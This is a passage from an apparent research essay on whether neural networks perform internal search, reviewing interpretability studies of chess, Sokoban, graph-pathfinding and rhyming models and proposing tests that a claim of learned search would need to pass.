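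This is a good reason for safety researchers to look for more than search, but not to widen the meaning of the word. *Searching for Searching for Search* mentions that one could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". If that counts as search, we can call a network a searcher whether or not it considers alternatives.

The same post illustrates the problem with defining search broadly enough to include every kind. Some methods generate random options and keep the best. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, repeatedly modifies a single option, while binary search repeatedly discards half of the remaining options. To cover all three, a definition has to describe search roughly as a process that starts with some sets of options, uses them to produce new sets, and ends by choosing an action. The post's author calls this definition "useless" for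 identifying search in a network.

The working definition is narrower on purpose. It requires several candidates and a score for each, so it excludes binary search and could miss ways of searching that no human has thought of. But it covers the case that matters most for the safety argument, because scores imply an objective that somebody might want to know.

### Stored answers and stored scores

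*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that passes for an intelligent person in a conversation of, say, an hour. The machine stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its own side reads sensibly. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

Block argues that the machine isn't intelligent, even though it would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes the argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its processing, counts against its intelligence. Whoever is right, a claim about search depends only on Block's more modest point that two systems can have the same actual and potential behavior and still process information differently.

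Block's machine searches in an everyday sense, since it has to find the right entry. So does the table network, and we could describe its sixteen patterns as candidates with scores. But those scores measure how well each pattern matches the input, whereas a search over moves needs scores for how good it would be to go left or right.

A table that stores a score for each move is a harder case. Suppose a network has memorized how good each available move is in every familiar position, and plays the move with the highest stored value. This network has candidates, scores and a comparison. Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice* that some reinforcement learning methods can rely on cached values like these, while others evaluate actions through their consequences.

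Sion also describes an intermediate method, the successor representation, which stores predictions of where each action leads. It scores each action by multiplying the predicted share of time in each place by that place's current value, then adding the results. In an invented example, going left means spending 90% of the time by a river and 10% in an orchard, while going right means 20% by the river and 80% in the orchard. If the river is worth 1 and the orchard 0, left scores 0.9 and right scores 0.2. If those values swap, the scores change at once to 0.1 and 0.8. A system that had stored only the original scores would keep going left until it learned new ones.

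A searching system has to score its options against its present objective, but it doesn't have to simulate every path step by step. Stored predictions therefore seem compatible with search, since the system can use them to do the scoring. Stored scores are better described as a more detailed kind of stored answer, because the system looks them up instead of working them out.

### A bag of heuristics

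A network can also respond sensibly to inputs it has never seen without following a single general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solved short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. They copied activations from one problem into another to find which parts of each model mattered for the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to get the answers right.

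Most of those neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even. The researchers assigned 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered the model's accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from an original 95%. No rule gives the answer alone, but many small increases to the same number's score make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorization and a proper algorithm.

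The bag of heuristics ends with a list of candidate numbers and a score for each, so it counts as a search on the thin definition. A real search for 226 − 68 could try different numbers and score each by how close it comes to 226 when 68 is added. In the bag, 158 wins because several patterns in the question point to it, and nothing checks whether 158 + 68 is 226.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a task that seems to require scoring two options. They asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The obvious procedure is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare the results. To test whether the models did this, the researchers used different sets of facts to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. This table shows the share of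 the variation in one model's preferences that each set explained for metric lengths.

| Facts used for the prediction | All questions | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the lengths | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which side has the larger number, and which has the larger unit | 81.7% | 76.3% |

When two lengths were nearly tied, two crude cues predicted the model's preferences well. If the model had scored each length a little inaccurately, those preferences should have been mostly noise. These close cases are much more informative than the full set of questions, which alone might suggest that the model converts the lengths. Changing the hidden states along directions linked to the cues also shifted the model's answers, though parasite features are a reason to interpret such directions with some caution.

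In this account, no variable describes just one of the two options. For example, "the left side has the larger number" is a fact about both. This helps distinguish the account from search, where the left option has a score that doesn't depend on what is on the right.

Rules of thumb can still be part of a search. A chess program might count the pieces to score the position that a move leads to, whereas a rule like "take the queen if you can" recommends a move directly. *Searching for Searching for Search* adds that a network with a limited number of steps has to approximate any open-ended search with heuristics. So finding heuristics inside a network doesn't show that it isn't searching, but we would still need to find out what they are scoring.

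### One plan is not a choice between plans

A chess player who has memorized an opening knows the next five moves before playing the first. A researcher could find those moves in the player's brain, and even change them, although the player considered no alternatives.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think that earlier research often overstated how much finding a future word in a model's hidden states shows about planning. Future outputs can be predictable without planning, as in a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They propose that a model plans when its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. For instance, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a word it will write.

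These are good conditions for planning, but they don't require a search. A model could meet both without representing "bookkeeper", a rival candidate that would have needed "a" instead of "an". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses similar criteria to separate planning from improvisation, in which the representation has an effect only just before the word appears. Those criteria don't require rival candidates either. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) separately examines how far a model's hidden states look ahead and whether they preserve alternative correct continuations.

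Finding an alternative represented in a network isn't enough to show that the network searches. Sion separates three things a researcher might find: information about a possible future, a process that constructs or updates that information, and an influence of the information on the choice. A hidden state could contain a path the network didn't take simply because the prompt described it.

Rejected options can also appear to be represented in a model when they aren't. In one of Sion's experiments, a decoder that could tell which option the model had chosen could work out the rejected one by elimination. A redesigned experiment removed this shortcut, and the decoder was then right 52.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Sion notes that this doesn't show that the model lacked representations of rejected options.

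This problem is worse in the game of left and right. The rejected side has a score of 1 only on the input 1111, where the scores tie and the answer is left. So a decoder that always output 0 for the rejected side's score would be correct on 15 of the 16 inputs without using any information from the network.

### An exact method without candidates

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A search would consider the three moves, then the possible replies, and so on. But you can also find the winning move with a formula, by dividing the number of sticks by 4 and removing as many sticks as the remainder. With 21 sticks, you take one, which leaves 20. Whatever your opponent takes, you can bring the pile down to 16, then 12, 8, 4 and 0. If the remainder is 0, every move loses against good play.

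The formula gives the perfect move for a pile of any size, so it is neither a table of stored answers nor a rule of thumb. A network that used it would keep winning with piles far larger than any in its training data, without comparing moves.

### Does a search have to take longer on hard problems?

Many searches take longer when a problem is harder. A plain layered network can't do this within one pass, but it may still be able to search, because some searches need only a fixed number of steps. Demski notes that if scoring takes little enough compute, a search can check every option and output the best. The search in the game of left and right always scores two sides, and binary search through 1,000 names never needs more than ten steps.

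Using more computation on some problems than on others doesn't prove that a network is searching either. Long division takes more steps for longer numbers, but it follows a fixed procedure. If a network does better with extra computation time, as the Sokoban network does, it might be searching or completing some other long calculation.

A fixed number of layers limits what kind of search a network can run. With b options at each move, looking D moves ahead leads to b^D outcomes. A minimax search can score all of them in parallel, but it then needs D sequential rounds to take the best or worst at each level. Looking four moves ahead with three options per move takes four rounds and produces 81 outcomes. With 30 options, as in a typical chess position, it still takes four rounds but produces 810,000 outcomes. A layered network would be too narrow to score every outcome long before it had too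 few layers for the rounds, so a trained chess network that searches presumably considers only a few promising lines.

*Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a borderline case. The network runs A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a short route by extending the most promising partial route first. It builds a search tree in an external memory, and a neural controller directs every step. However, its designers compiled the weights from a list of one problem's valid states and transitions. The paper says that the weights contain a finite search procedure, not a general A* solver.

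Whether the network searches should depend on what would happen if someone changed the cost of a road in its memory. If the controller then extended a different route, the network would be using the costs to choose. If the controller's transitions covered only the original run, the network would be repeating the record of an earlier search, much as Putnam's rock repeats a trace.

### How many algorithms fit one small network?

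Even when explanations all describe the same kind of procedure and the mappings are fairly strict, an enormous number of them can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the passing explanations for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

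They tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

The other count started from the algorithm. XOR can be written as many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 56 formulas of limited depth and tested two of them by intervening on groups of neurons. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 successful mappings in total. None of the mappings needed rotations or nonlinear alignment maps.

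Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further.

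These totals exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. The location may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a network searches. But different formulas also passed, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations, if they are useful for prediction and control, or requiring stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. If a researcher reports that a search passes an intervention test, we should want to know how many other algorithms they tried.

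Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare networks without first naming the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they make variants of the two networks by altering parts that don't affect the behavior in question. They then measure how often a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The two networks get a score of 0 if this is always the case and 1 if it happens only as often as chance would predict.

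The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each of six known methods into 100 networks. Four of the methods sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorter and a counter averaged 0.01.

This suggests testing for search by building a network that definitely searches and measuring how closely a trained network resembles it. A low score would be hard to interpret, since there are many ways to search, and a high score would show similar hidden states but not necessarily the same steps. Sun and Toneva also found that they had to choose a level of detail before they could sensibly define equivalence. "Search" is a very coarse level, and anyone using this test would have to specify which differences between two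 searches to ignore.

### What a model of search must contain

For an input x and k candidates, a minimal causal model of search has the following variables:

- the candidates c1, …, ck
- a score for each candidate, si = V(ci, x), where V measures how well the candidate does on the objective
- the position j of the highest score
- the output, which is cj or the first step of cj.

The comparison must happen inside the network, so the final choice of a token does not count. V must also compute a candidate's score from what the candidate would lead to. If V only looked up a stored number for each pair of candidate and input, the model would describe a lookup table.

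The scores of the rejected candidates matter most, because stored answers and rules of thumb can imitate almost everything else. Suppose three plans score 7, 5 and 2, and the network chooses the first. If we raise the third score to 8, the network should switch to the third plan. If we instead lower the first score to 4, it should switch to the second. Raising the third score from 2 to 4 should change nothing. A network that remembers only one plan has no second plan to switch to. The formula for the stick game has no scores to change, and in the comparison of lengths, changing a cue affects both options together.

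A search can reject a candidate without fully scoring it. Many chess programs stop examining a move as soon as they find a reply that makes it worse than the best move so far. This establishes only that the move's score is below some limit. A model of such a search needs both a variable for that limit and the rule that removes the candidate. If the search runs in rounds, the model also needs the best candidate so far and the links through which one round affects the next.

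The computing network has the required variables. We could also describe it as checking a fixed rule, but with two options and scores of 0 or 1, that description has the same variables under different names, so the two descriptions differ only in wording. They would differ in substance with more options. With a third option, a search needs one more score and the same kind of comparison, while the fixed rule needs rewriting.

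The score also needn't be a number that the network stores for each plan. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the Sokoban network tends to select short paths because they connect to the target sooner, not because it gives them higher values. To test this, an experimenter would have to delay a path instead of lowering its score.

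## Do the published cases of search inside networks hold up?

Researchers have reported look-ahead, planning or search inside networks that play chess, solve Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), find paths through graphs and write rhymes. None of these reports establishes every part of a search. The evidence is most complete for the Sokoban network, where researchers found competing paths and a mechanism that picks the stronger one.

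### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone. The network takes one position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives every legal move a probability. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Its training data came from searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it learned to predict what a search would choose. It could do that by searching, or by recognizing positions in which certain moves tend to work.

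The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. The best line of play in each has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers guessed that it stores a future move on the square where the piece will land. They tested this with interchange interventions. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing one square's numbers in one layer with those from the altered position.

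Overwriting the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head, one of the parts that copy information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, switching off just the connection between those two squares had an effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Switching off the other 4,095 together did much less. A trained probe predicted the third move's landing square from the hidden states with 92% accuracy,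 compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The intervention experiments use a simple mapping. The squares are fixed parts of the network, and the researchers didn't have to train an alignment map to find the third move, so the mapping can't have done the computing. However, they didn't specify a causal model of a search. They measured how much probability the winning move lost, but didn't check whether Leela's new choice was the one a search would have made after the same change. Overwriting a square also replaces everything Leela stores there, which may include much more than a planned move.

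Jenner and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they studied a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. They say such a comparison might be called search. Their experiments therefore found one candidate line and no rejected ones. In a post introducing the paper, one of them considered the evidence of look-ahead clear but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

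Evidence that Leela considers the opponent's reply is also hard to find. A chess search has to consider it, yet overwriting the second move's square had little effect. The researchers suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The second explanation is plausible, since a search that overlooked a strong reply would rate the first move even higher. But if it is correct, we can't tell from this experiment whether Leela considers the reply.

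### Two lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for evidence that Leela considers lines it then rejects. It used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two promising lines roughly equal probability. Overwriting the square of the first move in one line made Leela favor the other line. Overwriting the square of the third move often had the same effect, so later moves in one line seem to influence whether Leela chooses the other.

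This is the best evidence that Leela considers more than one candidate. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. Even if Leela assessed each line separately, damaging one would raise the other's share in the final step, as it would in every network that ranks moves. Cruz also found that the attention head seems to carry information within each line, not between lines, which fits separate assessment.

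In longer puzzles, the same head carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responded to similar arrangements of landing squares whether they occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. We would expect an algorithm to repeat a step like this.

The results varied greatly by puzzle type, though. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single attention head mattered much. A probe could still decode the seventh move better than chance, but not accurately. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

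### Patterns that include future moves

*Evidence against learned search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that pattern matching would explain the results of Jenner and colleagues without any search. A network could memorize an arrangement of pieces in which a sacrifice wins as long as a rook can later reach a certain square. Overwriting the network's activations for that square would then disrupt the pattern, even if the network had never worked through the moves.

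The post tests the idea with Leela's other output, an estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced checkmate, it should be confident of winning. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move, and Leela found that move in slightly more than half of them. Its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% in the checkmate problems it solved, however long the checkmate took, and about 30% in those it failed to solve. It also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, whereas a player who calculates usually finds long ones harder.

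A co-author of the chess paper replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which may have found the first move by luck. The original study had tried to exclude lucky moves by discarding puzzles that the weaker network solved. The post concedes that its results also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. The co-author agrees that most of Leela's weights probably store knowledge and patterns.

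The composed problems are therefore weak evidence against look-ahead in the original puzzles, but stronger evidence against the idea that Leela generally calculates a win before choosing its move.

### Winning moves that Leela drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final layer produced a different one.

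When repeated on unsolved puzzles, the earlier tests showed similar signs of look-ahead. The third move's landing square was unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In a subset where look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer, switching off the single attention connection cost that move its first place in 29.9% of cases.

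Most of the dropped solutions looked risky. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The researchers suspected that late layers bias Leela toward safe moves. To test this, they found a direction in the hidden state that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. When they shifted the hidden state along that direction at layer 13, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

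Part of that success probably has a different explanation. With the same push toward bolder play, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no apparent correct answer to recover. Bolder play seems to help in puzzles generally, because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still supports the idea that a preference for safe moves was suppressing solutions.

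Leela's look-ahead influences its move, but other factors can outweigh it. In a chess program that always follows its opening book, the scores have no influence on the move.

In separate passes, Leela evaluated the position after the winning move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the first position the better chance of winning. A program that tried only those two moves and compared Leela's evaluations would therefore have chosen correctly almost every time. This suggests that a single pass doesn't reliably match even this very simple search.

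Perhaps the preference for safety is just part of how Leela scores moves. If so, the scoring differs from what Leela was trained to produce. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The researchers think the preference is sensible in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it does harm.

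### Planned routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied networks of the same design, with three layers that run three times before each move. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards and had no built-in model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, how the player would next enter it and which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had 15 extra rounds of computation before its first move.

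The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They changed its hidden state by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and by adding the probe's direction for a first step along the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the share of levels the network solved by the long route.

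| Route they changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network acts on the routes. They don't show how it selects between them, because the experimenters blocked one route and started the other. They never made the long route look better and then let the network select a route itself.

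The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from individual examples. In one, the network first plans a short route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the plans without probes. Their network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In one channel, for example, strong activity at a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the planned routes of the boxes and the player.

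Erasing what the path channels remembered from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased a random set of 37 path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. Editing the box channels to produce a different action worked 86.3% of the time. This mapping uses the network's own channels without rotating them, so it satisfies the stricter limits on mappings. The researchers also report that the earlier probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

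They could then read from the weights how the network builds a route:

1. It starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets.
2. In each round, it extends them by about a square per layer, and prefers to continue straight.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

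The researchers tested the third step by making negative values positive in cases where a neighboring part of a plan had suddenly weakened. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans.

The fourth step is a comparison inside the network, which the chess studies had not established. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one shut down the other. Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

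### What does the Sokoban network score?

The strength of a path's activation works as a score. Targets strengthen the activation and obstacles weaken it, so the score depends partly on where the path leads. It doesn't reflect the path's length, even though training penalized the network slightly for each step.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network normally chooses shorter routes only because they connect sooner. They started it with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This result supports their account of the mechanism, but it comes from a single specially built level.

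Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal objective that differs harmlessly from the training reward. That is a reasonable application of Hubinger and colleagues' definition if activation strength counts as an explicit objective. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network compares directions on one square. A training level has four boxes, and a good player has to decide which box goes to which target and in what order. Nobody has shown that the network scores whole plans for doing this. The researchers can't yet explain when it switches from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level can alter its plan.

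The network also has a limitation that a textbook search program would not have. It trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its planned paths fade after about 10 to 15 squares, so it fails on a zigzag level once the board is larger than 15 by 15.

The researchers reasoned that the weights for maintaining and extending paths were too weak for long distances. Multiplying those weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and another kind of level up to 40 by 40. (The main text gives 1.4 as the factor for the largest level, but the appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that factor.) The network's final layers accept only one board size, so on larger boards the researchers used a small trained probe to read the next move.

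This is the kind of evidence that Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for, because an account of the network's internals successfully predicted new cases. The evidence is stronger for the account of how paths grow than for the claim that the network compares plans. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels, and most showed the same suppression between competing directions.

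### Finding a path through a graph

Smaller tasks let researchers describe a network's algorithm more fully. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 tree diagrams, each with 16 points branching out from a root. The network receives the root, a goal at the end of a branch, and the connections between the points, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

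The network works backward from the goal. After the first layer, it holds the goal at the final position of the input. Each later layer moves one step up the tree, so with six layers it can take up to five steps.

To test this, the researchers paired trees that had the same point at a given height above the goal. They replaced an attention head's output on one tree with its output on the other. If the head passes on only the identity of that point, the swap should change nothing. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance.

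That is strong support for the algorithm, and the mapping uses ordinary parts of the network. But the algorithm isn't a search under the working definition because, like the formula for the stick game, it finds the answer without scoring alternatives. Every point except the root has exactly one parent, so there is only one path up from any point.

To find longer paths, the network builds several partial paths in parallel, at positions in the input that it no longer needs for other information, and joins those that overlap. It also uses a rule of thumb that raises the probability of next points that aren't dead ends. The partial paths are a little like candidates, but the network joins them because they fit together, and no one has shown that it scores them against each other.

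In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues used graphs in which several edges can lead into and out of a point. Given a start and a goal, the network has to choose the next point on a route between them. To find the algorithm the network used, they altered individual attention weights and parts of the input, and traced which operations affected the answer.

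"Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search" found that a transformer trained to search graphs works out, for every point at once, which other points can be reached from it. For example, if one layer has established that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can establish that 1 leads to 5. Joining paths this way lets the number of points the network can search grow exponentially with the number of layers.

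The network could give each possible next step a yes-or-no score for whether the goal is reachable from it, which makes this case closer to search than the tree network. But a network that has joined up a path to the goal can also read the next step from that path, without comparing it with other possible steps.

Training data strongly affected what these networks learned. A model trained on simple random graphs did poorly when it had to look several steps ahead, because such graphs rarely require it. A model trained on graphs designed to defeat shortcuts was nearly perfect. When the training problems required at most 12 steps of look-ahead, the model also handled 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and making the models bigger didn't solve the problem.

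Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for a related task, deciding whether two points are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it for graphs up to 3^L steps across (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three). The network learns an exact method if most training graphs are within that limit, but if most are beyond it, the network learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when the training graphs were restricted to the limit. We therefore can't tell from a network's design and task alone whether it will learn an algorithm.

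The exact method amounts to repeatedly multiplying a table of connections by itself, and it doesn't score candidates either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) continues the theoretical work on how training produces such methods.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known case in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers described the model's hidden states using features from a second network trained to imitate parts of it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with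 "green".

Both "rabbit" and "habit" were present as candidates, and weakening "rabbit" led the model to "habit", as we would expect from a search. But few words rhyme with "grab it", so the model might have arrived at "habit" even without a search once it lost its planned word. The experiment with "green" shows that a word in this position can control the line even if it was never a serious candidate. That is good evidence that the model had a plan, but it doesn't show that the model had scored "rabbit" and "habit" against each other.

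Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this type are local because they rest on effects measured within one prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

Later studies of other models found less planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, improvises on the same rhyming task. Hanna and Ameisen found that models in the Qwen-3 family often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

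### Search in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain an explicit search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such searches in the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 by 9 grid, and the first to get four in a line wins.

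The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analyzed 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 models whose full text they could see. Another language model turned each text into a tree of the moves it considered, the replies it expected and so on. Because the candidates are written out in the text, we can ask whether the search determines the move without first using an alignment map to find them.

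Chen and colleagues compared two methods of predicting each move from its tree. One used minimax to work back from scores of the positions at the ends of the branches. The other used only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second method predicted better for every model they tested. On turns where only one method was right, the second was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

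They also deleted parts of the reasoning in three models, and let each model choose again from what was left.

| Text deleted | How often the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Final decision and everything about one rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but with the immediate assessment of the chosen move restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
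| As in the fourth row, but with deeper look-ahead restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The text about the chosen move clearly matters, but the deeper look-ahead has little effect. These models might still be doing a shallow search, scoring several moves one step ahead and picking the best.

The deletions don't establish that either. Removing a rejected move should have little effect on a search, because that move would have lost the comparison anyway. It should also have little effect if the model's choice was fixed early and the text about other moves didn't influence it. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by rewriting the text about a rejected move so that the move appears to win, then checking whether the model switches to it.

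The tournament included models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may use deep look-ahead more. The results also don't establish what happens inside the models as they write each word.

### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the networks by how much of a search researchers have found inside them. It leaves out four-in-a-row, where the search is in the text.

| Network | Candidates | Scores | Comparison | Selection |
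|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Competing paths | Activation strength, which targets raise and obstacles lower | Stronger direction suppresses weaker one | Follows the stronger path in specially built levels |
| Chess | Two lines in some puzzles | Seem to depend partly on later moves | May occur only in the final output | Other preferences can override look-ahead |
| Rhyming | Two words in one example | Not identified | Not identified | Suppressing one word led to the other |
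| General graphs | Possible next steps | Perhaps whether each leads to the goal | Not identified | Next step on a route to the goal |
| Trees | None on short paths | None on short paths | None on short paths | Follows the only path |

Chess ranks above rhyming because Cruz changed the later moves of one line and found, across hundreds of puzzles, that this affected the choice of another line. Rhyming ranks above general graphs because researchers suppressed one candidate rhyme and the network switched to a rival. The second ranking is debatable, since the rhyming result depends on a few interventions, while the method for general graphs gives each next step something that could work as a score.

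Ranking the cases by how well researchers understand the algorithm would give quite a different order. The tree network would come first or second, although it is the weakest case of search, and the chess network would come well below it.

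## What would a claim of internal search have to show?

Researchers chose their own tests for each published case, so we could compare the results only by working out afterwards what each experiment could show. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, found that most studies in the field use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure.

A claim of search could instead go through a fixed series of eight steps. Most of them are necessary because, for each one, something that doesn't search can pass the other seven.

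### Step 1: Write down the search and its rivals

Different algorithms can give the same correct answers, so a network's match with a search algorithm is weak evidence of search until we know which other algorithms would also match. Researchers should write the search as a causal model that includes its candidates, their scores, the comparison between them and the final choice. They should also write causal models of at least two rival algorithms. One rival should look up stored answers, and another should be the most plausible alternative for the task. For a chess network, that alternative might recognize a pattern and propose a single line of play.

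Experiments can only separate these models where their predictions differ. In the game of left and right, there are 256 ways to replace the score of left. Minimax and the friendly search give different answers for 80 of them, if we include the friendly search's final check of the base input against its list of exceptions. If an experimenter chose replacements at random, more than two thirds would typically fail to distinguish the two models. They can find the useful ones from the two causal models alone, before doing any work on the network.

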